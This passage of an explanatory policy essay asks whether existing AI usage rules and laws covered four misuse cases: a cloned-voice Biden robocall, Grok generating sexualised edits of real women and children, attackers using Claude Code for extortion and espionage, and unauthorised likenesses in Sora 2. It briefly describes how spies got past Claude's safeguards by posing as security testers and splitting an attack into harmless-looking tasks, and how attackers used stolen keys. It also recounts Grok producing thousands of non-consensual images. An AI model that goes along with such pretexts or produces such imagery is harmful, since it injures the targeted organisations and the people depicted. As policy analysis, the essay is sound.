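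The no-go list turned a general ban on impersonation into a rule that software could check, but it covered few people. Nover's *Hello?* mentions fake audio that hurt the Indonesian candidate Anies Baswedan by imitating one of his political backers criticising him. Extending the list to Indonesian candidates would not have prevented this, because the backer was not a candidate.

### A 1991 statute and AI voices

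The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids most calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has agreed beforehand. Congress did not define the phrase. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a ruling released on February 8, confirmed that the phrase includes AI-generated voices. The FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words.

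The FCC issued the ruling only 18 days after the robocalls, but it had opened an inquiry 66 days before them, on November 16, 2023, and had already suggested that the statute covered voice cloning. None of the commenters opposed this reading.

The act is a narrow rule because it applies to one way of making phone calls. It still covered a technology that hardly anyone foresaw in 1991, because its drafters named a feature of the call (an artificial voice) rather than a particular machine. It also covers honest AI calls, so a bank that uses a cloned voice to remind customers about a payment generally needs their consent.

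The act requires the consent of the person who answers the phone, but OpenAI's voice rule requires the consent of the person whose voice the customer copies. An actor whose cloned voice is used in phone calls therefore cannot rely on the act if everyone who receives the calls has agreed to them.

The ruling may not have been necessary for Kramer's calls. They played a recording, so they seem to have used a "prerecorded" voice however he obtained it. The FCC had already imposed a penalty of more than $5 million under the act for robocalls meant to discourage people from voting in 2020. The ruling matters more for AI systems that hold a live conversation, because their operators might otherwise have argued that the act did not apply.

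In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the FCC did not accuse Kramer of breaking the 1991 act. A violation of the caller ID law does not depend on what the caller says, so the law would have applied equally if Kramer had hired a human impressionist, but it would not have applied if he had displayed his own number.

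Other attempts at enforcement had mixed results. In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate (NHPR, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). He had admitted arranging the calls, but told the jury they were a warning about the dangers of AI. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

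In a separate civil case, a federal court found that Kramer had violated the Voting Rights Act, the 1991 telephone act and two state laws, according to the League of Women Voters, one of the plaintiffs. It also barred him from running similar robocall campaigns nationwide. He never appeared in court, so the court ruled on the 1991 act without hearing a defence from him.

The FCC also proposed more specific rules. Its *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) appeared in the Federal Register as a proposed rule on September 10, 2024, seven months after the FCC ruled on the existing text. The FCC could interpret an existing phrase within weeks, but new wording had to go through public consultation.

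### Sexualised images from Grok

In late December 2025, people began using Grok in large numbers to undress women in photographs. Davidson and colleagues cite at least 20,000 such images of women and children after December 25. Sometimes Grok did not fully comply and put the woman in a small bikini instead.

xAI's terms at the time dealt with child safety, privacy and illegal activity, so the images of children clearly broke them. Its policy also prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. But it had no specific rule on intimate images made without consent, and a reviewer might have doubted whether a picture of a woman in a bikini was pornographic. A rule based on consent would have avoided this question.

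This misuse was easy to notice because Grok posted many of the images publicly on the social network X. Enforcement was the main problem. xAI said it would suspend users who made such images, but Davidson and colleagues wrote on January 12 that little had been done. Later that week, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

Suspending users was a poor remedy because Grok would still make the same kind of image for anyone else who typed a few words. xAI controlled the model, so it could stop thousands of users at once by changing what the model would do. A usage policy puts the duty on users, which works badly when the product readily does what the policy forbids.

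The company eventually changed its policy too, banning sexualised alterations of real people. ConductAtlas first captured the ban on July 12, 2026, 199 days after December 25, though the company may have adopted the wording somewhat earlier.

The European Commission declared the images illegal within weeks, so existing European law covered them at least in part. The EU then banned AI "nudification" apps themselves through an amendment to the AI Act, which took effect on July 27, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The ban started applying on December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

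The specific European ban started to apply 342 days after the wave of Grok images began. DeepNude, an app that produced fake nude pictures of women from ordinary photographs, had become notorious in June 2019, more than seven years before the ban applied.

The nudification ban names a tool that already existed, so companies can clearly see what they may not offer. The 1991 telephone act, by contrast, covered a new tool through old wording. How well the ban covers later tools will depend on whether courts read "nudification" to include, for example, a video that makes a clothed person appear to perform a sexual act.

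### Extortion and espionage with AI agents

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000. In November the company described the espionage campaign that Guru and colleagues later analysed. A group that Anthropic believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets, including government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

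Anthropic already prohibited both operations. Its June 2024 policy banned gaining unauthorised access to computer systems, and the rule applied whether a person or an agent typed the commands.

On August 15, 2025, Anthropic announced a more specific rule, its new section on computer misuse, citing its March 2025 threat report. The section took effect on September 15, about six months after that report. Anthropic had written the rule before it published the extortion case, and it detected the espionage campaign at about the time the rule took effect.

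The new text could have done little to deter the spies. They told Claude that they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences, which the policy expressly allowed with the owner's consent, and they split the attack into tasks that looked harmless separately. Exact wording made little difference because Claude could not check the lie, just as a classifier cannot determine from a script about bail money whether anyone has had an accident.

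Anthropic detected the campaign only after Claude had begun attacking targets. It banned the accounts, notified those affected, and then concentrated on improving its safeguards. Guru and colleagues report that the company updated its classifiers and began developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps on their own. It also introduced classifiers that block requests in real time on its most capable models.

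These measures seem to have helped most where Anthropic applied them. In the nine months covered by its September 2026 report, the company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have the strongest safeguards. All the cyber cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. The safeguards may not explain the whole difference, because criminals may also have found the older models cheaper or easier to access.

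Anthropic later reported that the approach it had documented in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, from state agencies to individuals. Banning accounts has also become less effective, because some attackers stole the keys that companies use to connect to AI services. One attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing such an account stops the attack but also cuts off the victim.

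### Likenesses in Sora 2

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, on September 30, 2025, along with an app for sharing the results. Users could create a digital version of themselves, at first called a "cameo", and decide who could put it in videos. OpenAI required such permission for depictions of living people but deliberately allowed depictions of historical figures.

Users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and on October 16 OpenAI granted his estate's request to pause videos that depicted him. It also said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask it to exclude those figures' likenesses. No existing rule had forbidden the videos solely because King had not consented to them.

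The actor Bryan Cranston had a different complaint. Some users had generated his voice and likeness without his permission. In a joint statement on October 20 with Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI said that from the start its policy had required people to opt in. The rule had therefore covered Cranston, but the software had not enforced it. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

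OpenAI's usage policy now bans unauthorised likenesses that could confuse people. That ban still does not clearly cover an absurd video of King with a visible watermark, since few viewers would think it was real. The family objected that the videos were degrading, which a rule against confusion does not address.

By March 23, 2026, OpenAI had described a longer list of controls. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that people could withdraw permission to use their digital version, now called a "character", and delete or report videos that featured it. OpenAI also restricted embarrassing uses and large changes to a person's appearance. These controls let people object to particular uses after agreeing to be copied, which voice consent checks mostly don't allow.

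When a user uploaded a photograph of someone else, OpenAI relied on much weaker evidence of consent. The user only had to attest that the people in it had consented, so a user who lied would have passed the check. OpenAI applied stricter safeguards to videos made from these photographs and always watermarked them when users shared them. It published no outside tests of how well any of the controls worked.

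### Answers and dates

| Case | Did a rule already forbid it? | Did a safeguard detect it? | Did anyone enforce the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall | Yes, in ElevenLabs' terms and at least one federal law | No, an outside company traced the audio | ElevenLabs suspended an account within a week, and the FCC fined Kramer after eight months |
| Grok images | Yes for children and pornography, unclear for bikini images | Grok refused some requests, but many images were public | Little at first, until X restricted the editing of photographs |
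| Attacks with AI agents | Yes | Yes for the espionage, but only after the attacks had begun | Anthropic banned the accounts |
| Cranston in Sora 2 | Yes | Not reliably | OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after complaints |
| King in Sora 2 | No | There was no breach to detect | OpenAI paused the videos at the estate's request |

The time it took to get a more specific text or restriction varied from nothing to almost a year.

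| Misuse and starting date | More specific text or restriction | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall, January 21, 2024 | FCC ruling on AI voices, February 8, 2024 | 18 days |
| Biden robocall, January 21, 2024 | ElevenLabs' no-go voices, February 2024 | 11 to 39 days |
| Grok images, December 25, 2025 | xAI's ban on sexualised alterations, captured July 12, 2026 | At most 199 days |
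| Grok images, December 25, 2025 | EU ban on nudification apps, December 2, 2026 | 342 days |
| Agent espionage, detected in mid-September 2025 | Anthropic's section on computer compromise, September 15, 2025 | None |
| King videos, after September 30, 2025 | OpenAI's pause on depicting King, October 16, 2025 | At most 16 days |

The starting dates are debatable because they depend on which event counts as the first misuse. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023) describes how 4chan users shared fake clips of celebrities such as Emma Watson. ElevenLabs responded by announcing that free users could no longer create custom voices. Almost a year later, an election robocall used a cloned voice. ElevenLabs blocked the voices of political candidates about a year after the clips and a few weeks after the robocall.

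The kinds of text also require different amounts of work. OpenAI could act on its own to pause one person's likeness in a day. The FCC needed a vote on wording that Congress had already passed, while the EU had to amend a law that applies in 27 countries. A short lag is therefore weak evidence that an organisation cared more or wrote better rules.

### Failures of wording and failures of enforcement

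The videos of King were the only case that clearly broke no usage rule. The bikini images from Grok exposed a partial gap in the rules, since some readers might have thought the existing terms covered them. In the other cases, the rules covered the conduct, but it was hard to prevent or to find in time.

NPR's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024) reports both kinds of failure at other voice companies. Speechify prohibited cloning without consent but did not appear to have measures to enforce this, and PlayHT had no such policy. Both companies' tools produced convincing clones of politicians. PlayHT would have needed a rule before it could fairly penalise a user. Speechify already had a rule but needed a check, which it added more than two years later.

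When an existing rule covers a misuse but enforcement fails, a new rule can still help if it is easier to apply. ElevenLabs already banned impersonation, but its no-go list let software block certain voices without judging the user's intent. A ban on sexualised alterations of real people means reviewers don't have to argue about what counts as pornography. Anthropic's new section on computer misuse made the rules clearer to users, but it did not give Claude a way to distinguish spies from security testers.

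In these cases, the wording of general rules covered the new misuse. A ban on impersonation covered the robocall, and Anthropic's ban on unauthorised access covered attacks by AI agents, even though agents could not yet run such attacks when the rule was written. Narrow rules also covered new misuse when they named a lasting feature of the conduct, as the 1991 act did. The narrow wording that companies added afterwards mostly helped them enforce existing bans.

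### What four well-known cases cannot prove

Even if existing rules had fully covered all four of these incidents, that would be weak evidence that they cover almost all new kinds of misuse. If the rules covered only 70% of new kinds, four cases chosen at random would still all be covered about 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

These cases are also a biased sample. They became famous because they outraged many people, and people tend to be outraged by conduct that someone has already forbidden. Harms that develop slowly or that victims do not recognise would be less likely to make the news and less likely to be covered by a rule. The sample leaves out misuse that safeguards stopped before anyone heard about it, which makes enforcement look worse than it is.

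Reviewers can also more easily see that a broad clause covers some conduct after the harm has occurred. "Do not harm others" seems to apply to the robocall now, but a reviewer in 2023 might have hesitated over a politician's cloned voice in a sketch that was only slightly unfair. A fairer test would be to give reviewers the old policy and a description of the new conduct, without telling them the outcome, and count how often they agreed that it was a violation.

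All four cases involved harms that existed before these models did: voter suppression, sexual humiliation, extortion, spying and the unwanted use of someone's likeness. The cases can therefore show how well rules apply to new ways of causing known harms, but not how well they would apply to a harm nobody had imagined. Developers could provide better evidence by recording, for every new pattern of misuse their investigators find, which clause they first relied on and whether they had to write another. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, but not this information.
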